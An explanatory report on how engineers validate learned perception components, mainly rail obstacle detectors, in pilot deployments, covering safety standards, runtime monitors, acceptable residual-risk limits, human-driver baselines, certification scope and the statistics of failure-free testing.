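# Validating machine-learning safety methods in automotive, rail and space pilots

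## What a pilot is meant to show about a learned component

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Carmakers, railway suppliers and space agencies use such components mainly for perception, which means turning camera images and other sensor signals into a usable description of the surroundings. Before relying on one, engineers run a pilot deployment, a limited trial of the system in or close to the setting where it will work. They want to learn about residual risk, the risk that remains once every safety measure is in place.

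Driverless trains have run since the 1970s, but mostly on metros, where fences and platform doors allow the system to assume a clear track. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) contrasts metros with ordinary lines, where level crossings and open platforms rule out that assumption. The German research project safe.trAIn, described in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), is working on a regional train for such lines. It aims for grade of automation 4 (GoA4), the highest on the rail scale, which means running with no staff on board. Neural networks would check camera images for obstacles on the track in the driver's place.

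According to Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, the networks take over only part of a driver's work, though it is the hardest part. Even human drivers' performance depends heavily on conditions. In German field experiments that they cite, drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. Any safety claim must therefore specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which a system is meant to operate. A pilot's result becomes one item in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

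### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Approval of conventional safety-critical software rests on a chain of evidence. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. As *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains, an assessor can then confirm that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) found that neural networks break this chain at traceability, coverage and verification. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) applies the same analysis to the railway.

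Suppose the detector must report a person standing between the rails. Engineers could trace this requirement to a specific routine in a hand-written program, but they can't trace it to specific parts of a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters, or weights, set by a training algorithm, and nobody can say which of them implement the requirement.

A team can also reach full code coverage and learn almost nothing about its detector. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have executed, because a branch that no test reaches may hide unwanted behaviour. A neural network's code hardly branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, whether the image shows an empty track or a child on the rails. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input reached 100% code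 coverage.

Researchers have proposed substitutes based on the activity of a network's neurons, its internal computing units. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found defects in a leading one, Neural Coverage, which rises with the spread of the neurons' outputs across a test set. Adding tests can lower the score. If two images drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100; two more images at +5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5, although the larger set still includes both original images. The measure's inventors had suggested counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers. The score also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Older measures that use thresholds avoid these defects.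 Even so, coverage is not a measure of how well a test set reveals faults, since a set made up entirely of odd, difficult cases may expose many faults while covering little.

Human review is also less effective, because a reviewer cannot check a table of weights for accuracy and consistency as they would a written requirement. Tests on separate data make up for some of this, so Thomas and Conrad regard the verification objectives as partly achievable.

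Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write down a full specification of the task, as Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022) note in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Most of the requirements exist only implicitly, in the images used for training and testing. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting difference between the intended function and the specified one the "semantic gap". If no image shows a person lying across the rails, the requirement to detect one is in effect missing, and a review of documents will not reveal the omission.

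This is a practical worry for trains because public data are scarce. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 12,205 frames with 33,556 marked people, but the people are actors and every frame comes from one test centre in Görlitz. Thomas and Conrad see a partial remedy in "micro-ODDs", where engineers divide the ODD into many small sets of conditions, each with its own requirement, training-data check and tests. This restores some traceability and shows whether the tests cover the requirements, but it doesn't help with code coverage.

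Some networks may still be certifiable despite these problems. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network which stops learning before it enters service can already satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, because the objectives that are hard to meet with a network apply only at stricter levels, where failures have more serious consequences.

### Working as built and still unsafe

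If the train's camera breaks and the detector gets no images, the danger falls under functional safety, which means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctioning equipment or software. The detector may also miss a person because low sun shines into a working camera. That danger falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene that sets off a hazardous weakness of the system. SOTIF covers false alarms as well as misses. In one worked example in the SOTIF standard, a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and risks being hit from behind.

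The main standards divide the ground as follows:

- ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.
- ISO 21448 covers SOTIF in road vehicles, especially for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the surroundings.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, supplements both with the errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements in road vehicles.
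- EN 50126 lays down the life cycle through which railway suppliers develop a system and demonstrate its safety.
- EN 50716 sets requirements for railway software development; it mentions AI but offers no guidance on using or certifying it.

The road standards took time to get this far. In workshops that Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held for *Safely Entering the Deep*, Swedish automotive experts confirmed that ISO 26262, which calls for code inspection and structural coverage, largely conflicted with the nature of deep networks.

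ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios deliberately. Finding unknown hazardous scenarios is a large part of the reason for running field trials, which may reveal a triggering condition that nobody thought to simulate.

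Such a discovery provides little evidence of how dangerous the system is overall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average across all operation, such as a rate of fatal accidents. A test in which a dummy appears on the track at dusk concerns microscopic risk. Even a perfect score in a hundred such tests is not enough to calculate macroscopic risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and on scenarios that were not tested. A system with a low accident rate can also be almost certain to fail in a situation that rarely arises. To evaluate residual risk under ISO 21448, engineers have to estimate macroscopic risk and compare it with a limit that somebody must first set. The paper reviews ways to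 reduce the real-world driving needed for this evaluation and finds none that could fully replace field testing.

### The model and the safety method

A system may perform well in a pilot because of the model or because of the safety method that engineers applied to it. A common safety method is a runtime monitor, which checks a model in operation and signals when its output should not be trusted. Guerin and colleagues judge a monitor by three quantities. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to needless rejections. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, so neither is very informative without knowing how good the model was.

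In an aviation experiment, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*) trained a small network to find the runway in images of a landing approach. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, without any aircraft, and by their strict standard it made an error on about 20% of them. They then added three monitors. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. An out-of-distribution monitor, intended to detect inputs unlike the training data, compared simple image properties such as brightness with those of the training images. An "out-of-model-scope" monitor checked the network's internal values for signs of a wrong answer.

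Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Based on the reported figures, about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors still contained an error, compared with 20% of images before monitoring. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone would have left errors in nearly the same share of passed images while needlessly rejecting only 7% of all images.

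The same team also corrupted the images artificially. On images with medium blur, the out-of-distribution monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image, including the 58% on which the network was right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn that a monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, because a network can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. They recommend judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards.

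If a detector makes no errors during a pilot, the pilot provides no evidence that the monitor would have caught one. But if the monitor stops the train at every doubtful image, a clean record provides little evidence about the detector.

### The steps of realism

Zeller and colleagues plan to test the safe.trAIn detector in a fixed order. The model comes first on its own, then the complete software in simulation, then the software on its intended computer with physical sensors, and finally the train on real track. With the intermediate forms that other projects use, the steps are these:

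1. In a simulator, engineers can stage rare and dangerous scenes by the thousand and vary one condition at a time. The images are artificial, and a weakness that depends on real light or a dirty lens may never show.
2. Tests on target hardware run the software on the computer that the vehicle will carry. They bring out problems of speed, memory and connection to the sensors, often with simulated scenes.
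3. Recorded field data bring in real light, weather and clutter, and engineers can replay the same recording after every change. A recording cannot react, however: where the detector would have braked, the film simply runs on.
4. In shadow mode the model runs on live data while its outputs have no effect on the vehicle. This adds the ordinary flow of operation, including scenes that nobody selected, but not the consequences of the model's decisions.
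5. On a closed track the system can control the vehicle, so a trial can cover the whole chain from image to standstill. The scenes are staged once more.
6. Operation with a safety operator, a trained person on board who can take over, combines real surroundings with real control. Each takeover also cuts short the event that would have shown what the system does when left alone.
7. In unsupervised service nobody on board can step in, and the accident record finally includes the full results of the system's own errors.

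Projects do not always follow this order. AutomatedTrain, a German project led by the rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO, began with a laboratory mock-up in August 2024 and moved to a mock-up on a test track in Berlin that October. Shadow-mode runs, with a driver in full control, followed on the Stuttgart suburban network in March 2026, according to Bosch Engineering's *AutomatedTrain*.

The project's demonstration was also narrower than its announcement suggests. In September 2026 Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reported that the project had used a second train to show that GoA4 was technically achievable on open rail networks. Bosch Engineering says that train was tested at a dedicated test centre. The ODD excluded passengers and level crossings and limited speed to 40 km/h. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain*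 (2025), the project planned no safety-relevant function based on machine learning. The train reacts in the same way to every object on the track, partly to simplify approval. The demonstration is therefore evidence about driverless shunting and stabling, not about learned obstacle detection. The partners are, however, collecting data for future AI functions, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025).

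### From a field finding to a change

ISO 21448 treats testing as part of a cycle. Engineers search for weaknesses and triggering conditions, modify the function, and start again from the specification. After release, they monitor vehicles in the field to check whether their estimate of residual risk was right. Zeller and colleagues expect trains to need the same cycle. No dataset contains every unusual case, surroundings drift away from the training data, and new laws can add new tests.

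If shadow-mode runs reveal that a detector misses people in dark clothing at dusk, the quickest response is to narrow the ODD to daylight. This removes the exposure but also cuts much of the timetable. The engineers could also record and label more dusk scenes and retrain the detector, or redesign it to use higher-resolution images. They could add a monitor that signals when the light falls below the range in the training data, and accept the extra stops. Whichever they choose, they also have to revise the safety case, because its argument relied on detection at dusk.

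Retraining replaces the component on which all the earlier evidence was collected. Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's measured performance with one model and ODD is no guarantee of similar results for another pairing, so a retrained detector needs fresh tests of its monitor as well. Railway suppliers have traditionally updated safety-critical software at intervals of months or years because each re-assessment takes so long, which is too slow for a detector that needs frequent correction, for example after dark winter evenings.

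## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides

The assessor needs a limit for judging any update or new train a supplier submits. If a detector misses three of 500 people in a trial, nobody can call that a pass or a failure until someone has decided how many misses are tolerable.

On European main lines, the decision about how much risk is acceptable has to follow Implementing Regulation (EU) 402/2013, usually known as the common safety method. It sets no limit for obstacle detection. As Tagiew and Balaji explain, applicants can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, estimating the risk explicitly, or combining these methods.

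### Three routes to approval on the railway

A code of practice is a widely accepted set of rules, and a supplier who follows it can rely on the experience behind it. Much of railway safety relies on such codes. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British rail industry, two of whom had designed routes. These two said they assure the safety of a new line by following guidelines from earlier lines, which the industry updates after structural incidents.

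Learned obstacle detection has no such history. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the safe.trAIn project, that the partners identified more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources with relevant advice, but that there was too little experience with most of them to recommend how to apply them at a particular safety integrity level (SIL), a rating from 1 to 4 of how dependable a safety function must be.

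The railway software standard, EN 50716, lists artificial intelligence in its table of techniques as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels (SILs), as Röhrig (2025) notes in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the report on safe.trAIn by the assessor TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic. A supplier can depart from the standard, but must justify this for the specific application and prove that its own measures are effective enough for the SIL in question. Deleting the entry wouldn't help much. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska point out in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that the existing standards would still be insufficient, partly because they do not address whether training data are complete and unbiased.

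Few systems in use are suitable for comparison. Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so Thomas and Conrad expect only selected objectives to carry over to open lines. The remaining candidate is the human driver, whose performance is very hard to measure.

The remaining option is explicit risk estimation. Analysts estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and how severe the consequences would be, then work out how often the safety function may fail. According to Thomas and Conrad, Braband and colleagues did this in 2023 for selected automated driving functions and proposed levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 reserved for exceptional cases. Their work was part of ATO-Risk, a German research project on acceptance criteria for automated trains.

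Röhrig doubts that the ATO-Risk results fully apply to a learned detector. The project used a scoring method that so far exists only in a German pre-standard. The method lowers the required safety level where there are barriers, meaning anything that makes an accident rarer or less harmful. The argument for barriers relies partly on periodic tests. These tests are good at finding equipment that has broken since the last inspection, but a network that cannot recognise a crouching person has had that weakness since it entered service.

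Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, chose a strict target for freight trains. The detector may wrongly report a clear track at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3. They concluded from published performance data that a single learned channel could not achieve this, so they proposed three modules, each with two independent channels. They calculated that this design could meet the target at speeds up to 120 km/h. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which a developer would have to demonstrate with a statistical test.

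Work on a common European specification has not settled the matter either. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the European rail research project R2DATO, derives safety requirements for three modules of automated train operation but leaves perception to a separate part of the project. The analysts did not know whether anyone had planned to add their requirements to the system specification.

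### The 1% objective

The safe.trAIn partners estimated that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so they measured failure per obstacle instead of per hour. They used probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. Safety experts in the project then drew event trees, diagrams that follow an initial event through its possible outcomes with a probability on each branch. From these they derived a 1% limit on the probability of failure on demand, which Meller and colleagues equate with SIL 2.

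Here, failure probability means 1 minus recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector reports. A detector that finds 198 out of 200 people has a recall of 99%, so its failure probability of 1% just meets the limit.

To compare the per-obstacle and hourly targets roughly, suppose a train runs 2,700 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time. It would miss one obstacle in 100 years under the 1% limit and one in about 3,700 years under the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which makes the hourly target about 37 times as strict. The stricter target is for freight trains, even though their collisions endanger fewer people.

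The result also depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. If obstacles are ten times as common as the analysts assumed, a detector that meets the 1% limit will allow ten times as many collisions as they accepted. Accident records from one European region, described below, contain roughly three events per train per year. These include wild animals, fallen trees and thrown stones, so they don't refute the project's estimate, but they show that it depends heavily on which obstacles count as dangerous.

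Recall is also an incomplete measure of a detector. A detector that reported an obstacle in every image would have a recall of 100%, but it would violate one of the safety goals Thomas and Conrad list, avoiding unjustified emergency braking. Distance also matters because a train at 100 km/h needs several hundred metres to stop, so recognising a person 50 metres ahead should not count as a success. The 1% figure therefore means little without a required detection range and a limit on false alarms.

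Meller and colleagues regard their result as consistent with ATO-Risk. Röhrig, working on the same project, considered the ATO-Risk results only partly transferable, so the agreement is weak support for their result. Röhrig also found the project's choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds not yet convincing, possibly because of limited resources and data. The 1% is best read as a research project's working target, and no regulator has adopted it in any of these accounts.

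### The train driver as a baseline

Under the common safety method, a reference system must have proved safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can meet these requirements. Experts generally accept that a colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a camera-based detector could qualify through a fairly simple comparison of its performance with a human driver's. Systems with dissimilar inputs must be at least as safe, but need another reference system or another way to prove it.

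Comparing the machine with a human requires a figure for human performance, and the available figures differ enormously. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour, which would set a demanding target for the machine, and contrast it with a study that implies a less demanding one.

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of collisions that drivers prevent. Railways record collisions but rarely record the occasions when a driver stopped in time, so the number of obstacles is unknown. The estimate therefore relies on two main assumptions, that obstacles are equally common in good and poor visibility, and that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve. If both hold, the collision rate in poor visibility equals the rate at which obstacles appear, and any lower rate in good visibility is due to drivers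 stopping in time.

The data covered 921 accidents from January 2022 to January 2024, of which 611 had a usable location. Trains did 41.55% of their running on straight track in daylight, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%,

with a 95% interval from about 16% to 40%. Lahneche and colleagues round this to 30% in their conclusion. Across all conditions, the share falls to about 12%.

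| Assumption | What counts as a failure | Failures per 1,000 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Driver makes 10⁻³ errors per hour | An error in the hour when the obstacle appears | about 1 |
| safe.trAIn objective | The detector misses the obstacle | at most 10 |
| Lahneche and colleagues, good visibility | Collision | about 716 |
| Lahneche and colleagues, all conditions | Collision | about 882 |

Depending on the baseline, an automated train might have to handle 999 obstacles out of 1,000 or only 118. The baselines differ partly because they define failure differently. A driver may see a person, brake at once and still hit them because the train cannot stop in the remaining distance. The last two rows count such a collision as a failure, while the first two do not.

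The assumptions behind the 28% are also doubtful, and errors in them would bias the estimate in different directions. If drivers sometimes do stop in time at night or in a curve, there were more obstacles than the records suggest and drivers are better than the estimate. This is likely for some of the curves, since the team used a radius of 10 km as its threshold and concedes that a curve on an open plain hardly affects the view. But drivers are worse than the estimate if obstacles are more common at night, which may well be true of wild animals, one of the three most frequent categories. The 95% interval covers only sampling error, not either of these problems. Four of the six authors also worked for Futurail, which develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark.

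Even if the figure is right, it doesn't by itself justify a detector that misses 70% of the people it could detect. Lahneche and colleagues stress that even late braking lowers the speed of impact and therefore the risk of derailment. They want automated trains to detect obstacles at least as far away as a human driver would. A fair comparison would measure the harm done in collisions as well as the number of collisions avoided.

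Experiments can measure drivers more directly, though under less natural conditions. Tagiew and Balaji present 711 measurements from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. The drivers travelled at up to 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. On some routes eight cubes appeared in about half an hour, whereas a real driver may wait months for an obstacle. Neither the report nor the cleaned dataset includes the number of cubes the drivers missed, so researchers would still have to derive a human probability of failure on demand from the available raw data or from further experiments. Tagiew and Balaji hope the results will help the German standards group drafting DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human performance, to set targets, in which case a standards committee would make much of the decision about acceptable risk.

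### Averages on the road

Road authorities also compare machines with people, usually through one of two principles. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes both. A positive risk balance means that a vehicle with an automated driving system causes fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. "Globally at least as good" (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) means that a new system matches or exceeds the overall safety of the systems before it. Because this principle concerns overall safety, a new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere.

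To apply either principle before a vehicle has driven very far, engineers can estimate its risk from scenarios. For each scenario, such as another car cutting in, they estimate how often it occurs, simulate how often it ends in a crash, and weight the crashes by severity. Adding the results for every scenario in the operational design domain gives an overall risk to compare with that of human drivers. An error in a scenario's estimated frequency causes a proportional error in its contribution to the total.

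The choice of which human driver to compare an automated system with matters as much as it does on the railway. An average over all traffic includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. European type-approval rules instead require an automated system to be free from "unreasonable risk" and refer to a "competent and carefully driven" manual vehicle. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that these phrases still need converting into numbers. In one method, expert assessors rate people's driving, but so far this has produced only a proof of concept for the distance drivers keep on motorways. Extending it to every kind of scenario, and to the driving cultures of different European countries, would take far more work.

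The manufacturer assembles the safety case and decides when it is ready to submit, using an internal threshold that may be stricter than the law. The type-approval authority then decides whether the vehicle meets the legal requirements and, if it does, gives permission.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses an acceptance criterion to express how much risk is tolerable, for instance one crash from needless braking in so many million hours. A validation target specifies the evidence needed to claim that the criterion has been met, such as a number of test hours without that kind of event. The standard sets no universal value for either. The number of test hours depends on the criterion and the confidence required, and the result is reliable only to the extent that the test hours resemble ordinary driving.

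Critics often object that such averages can hide a transfer of risk. Suppose that 100 people a year die in a city's traffic, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. The city then introduces automated cars, which never speed but are poor at recognising pedestrians in dark clothing, and annual deaths change to 45 in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by a quarter, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half, and the additional victims may never have ridden in an automated car or agreed to its use.

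Supporters of the average reply that refusing the cars would lead to 25 more deaths a year, and that the people who would die are just as real. The present distribution of risk is also unfair. In Russian rail experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, human drivers noticed an adult-sized dummy at 323 metres on average and a child-sized one at 186 metres. A union safety official told Hunter and colleagues that when railway lines close, passengers drive instead, which raises overall risk, and that nobody discusses this.

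The reply is a good argument against demanding that no individual ever be worse off, since hardly any change in transport could meet that demand. It is less persuasive as a reason to look only at the total. An authority could require both a better average and a separate limit on the risk to pedestrians, cyclists or children, which would force the manufacturer in the example to fix its pedestrian detection first. The drawback is that gathering enough evidence to show that a group's risk has not increased takes longer, because deaths in any one group are rarer than deaths overall.

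### Spacecraft

An uncrewed satellite has no passengers on board or pedestrians in its path. If its learned navigation system misjudges the distance to another spacecraft, the likely results are a failed manoeuvre, a lost satellite or a collision. The organisation paying for the mission therefore largely decides how reliable the system must be. NASA, for example, sorts its missions into four risk classes by factors such as priority and cost, and tolerates more risk in a cheap demonstration than in a flagship observatory.

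Debris is different because it endangers other operators' satellites, sometimes for decades. NASA's debris standard limits the chance that a spacecraft in low orbit will collide with a large object to 1 in 1,000 over its orbital lifetime. The public is at risk mainly during re-entry, where the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground. Most of these limits apply to the whole mission, so engineers still have to work out how much of the permitted risk they can assign to a navigation network. Crewed missions, and manoeuvres near a space station, need much stricter targets.

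### What a certificate covers

Independent assessors rarely choose the limit on residual risk themselves. They check evidence against criteria, and that check can cover much less than the word "certified" suggests.

On 27 August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification for AI safety. The certificate covers the management processes of the product development and research centre of Dongfeng Motor Corporation, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. In such an audit, assessors examine how an organisation manages work such as handling datasets, training models, testing and monitoring vehicles in operation. They do not measure how often a particular car fails to detect a pedestrian. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification separately.

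Good processes make developers more likely to notice unsuitable training data or a weak test set, so the certificate is some evidence of safety. But two cars from the same certified centre could differ greatly in residual risk, and the certificate would not give an accident rate for either.

In the safe.trAIn assessment, Röhrig judged that the basic method for developing the detector and arguing its safety was promising, if carried out more fully and precisely. But in initial tests, the detector performed too poorly for its intended use. An audit limited to the method might have missed that poor performance.

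Products with a learned component are harder to assess than conventional equipment. Röhrig describes a shift from checking conformity with fixed rules to judging each case individually, which depends heavily on the examiner's expertise. The examiner must also judge whether an error rate measured in a limited set of tests will hold in real operation. Until the industry agrees on thresholds and test methods, two competent examiners could reach different verdicts on the same detector.

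## What failure-free operation proves statistically

An examiner judging an error rate needs to know how many trials it came from. A train that stopped for all ten test dummies may have an excellent detector or a poor one that got lucky. Ten trials are too few to tell which, but the examiner can calculate how many successes in a row a poor detector would be unlikely to achieve.

### The zero-failure bound

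The safe.trAIn objective is a probability of failure on demand of at most 1%. If the detector's true probability of missing an obstacle is p and the encounters are independent, the detector catches n obstacles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose engineers want a detector with p = 0.01 or worse to have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score. They need enough encounters that

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

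Taking logarithms gives n × ln(0.99) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(0.99) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The trial therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so 3/p is a good quick estimate of the number needed.

After 299 detections in a row, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "confidence". In the classical sense, 95% confidence means that an unacceptable detector would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The other meaning is a 95% probability that this particular detector is acceptable, which the test alone does not establish. If a supplier built only unacceptable detectors, the few that passed would all still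 be unacceptable.

A single miss fails the trial, even if the detector is well within the limit. Engineers can be more lenient by allowing one miss, which adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For p = 0.01, the smallest n that satisfies this is 473. A longer trial is also fairer to good detectors:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the detector misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
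|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A detector twice as good as required fails the shortest trial more than three times out of four.

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 encounters, see one miss, and then extend the trial to 473, the probability that a detector with p = 0.01 passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against this practice, known as optional stopping. Repeating the whole trial is worse. A supplier who makes cosmetic changes after each failure and tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting such a detector through, so an assessor needs to know about the failed attempts too.

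Sequential tests let engineers check the result after every event, because the error calculation already accounts for the repeated checks. They help most when some failures occur. They rarely shorten the minimum test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test shortens the minimum only if it would wrongly fail about 92% of the systems it was designed to accept.

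The project estimates that a train meets less than one dangerous obstacle per year. At that rate, one train would need about three centuries to encounter 299, so in practice the engineers have to stage the encounters.

### Rates per mile and per hour

A car's fatal crashes have no natural count of demands, so engineers use a rate λ per mile. Divide m miles into k short stretches, each with a probability λm/k of a death. The probability of no deaths is (1 − λm/k)ᵏ, which approaches e^(−λm) as the stretches get shorter. This is the Poisson version of the same bound, and it gives

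m ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ.

To show a death rate no higher than 1.26 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate in recent years, a fleet must drive about 238 million miles without a death. If the test allows one death, the distance rises to about 376 million miles. Demonstrating the previous section's freight-train target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 11,000 years for one train running 2,700 hours a year.

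According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but its worked example of an emergency braking system uses this formula with 67% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% would multiply the test distance by about 4.2. At 67%, however, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes one time in three.

The best-known figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show statistically that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test needs only 3.9 million miles for reported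 injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

Those distances assume a perfect record. A car whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have only about a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To demonstrate an improvement of that size, the fleet has to accumulate enough deaths for the difference to stand out from chance. The number of deaths in n miles varies by roughly the square root of the expected number, which leads to the formula

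n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of recognising the improvement if it exists. The result is about 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the automated cars about 99. If the improvement is only 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

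Even these distances may be too short, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Researchers had found the same obstacle in aviation much earlier. The rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate this rate. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish it for software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators responded by not asking for statistical proof that software meets the rate. They accept compliance with DO-178C instead, which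 can't easily be achieved for neural networks. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent evidence, including statistical testing, but usually for systems with less extreme targets.

Littlewood and Strigini also described how little an assessor can infer about the future from a failure-free record. Suppose the assessor has no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another T hours is t / (t + T). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next year and about a 9% chance of surviving the next ten. Strigini (2021) concludes that an argument for long safe operation of automated cars has to use what engineers knew before the driving began.

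### Where the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume that each encounter or mile is an independent draw from the conditions of future service. A trial on one afternoon, with one dummy on one stretch of track, does not meet this assumption, because whatever helped the detector on the first run will probably help it on the next. Suppose the 299 encounters consist of 30 set-ups with about ten nearly identical runs each. If every run in a set-up always has the same result, the trial amounts to 30 independent encounters, and the 95% bound on the miss probability is 9.5% instead of 1%.

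*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for doubt about whether test results are independent. The assessor states how strongly they believe that successive results depend on one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that if the assessor has any such doubt, a growing failure-free record at first raises the worst-case confidence they can justify, but later lowers it towards zero. A long stretch of easy conditions can produce a very long failure-free run even with a bad system. More repetitions under the same conditions don't remove the doubt about independence, so engineers have to vary the conditions.

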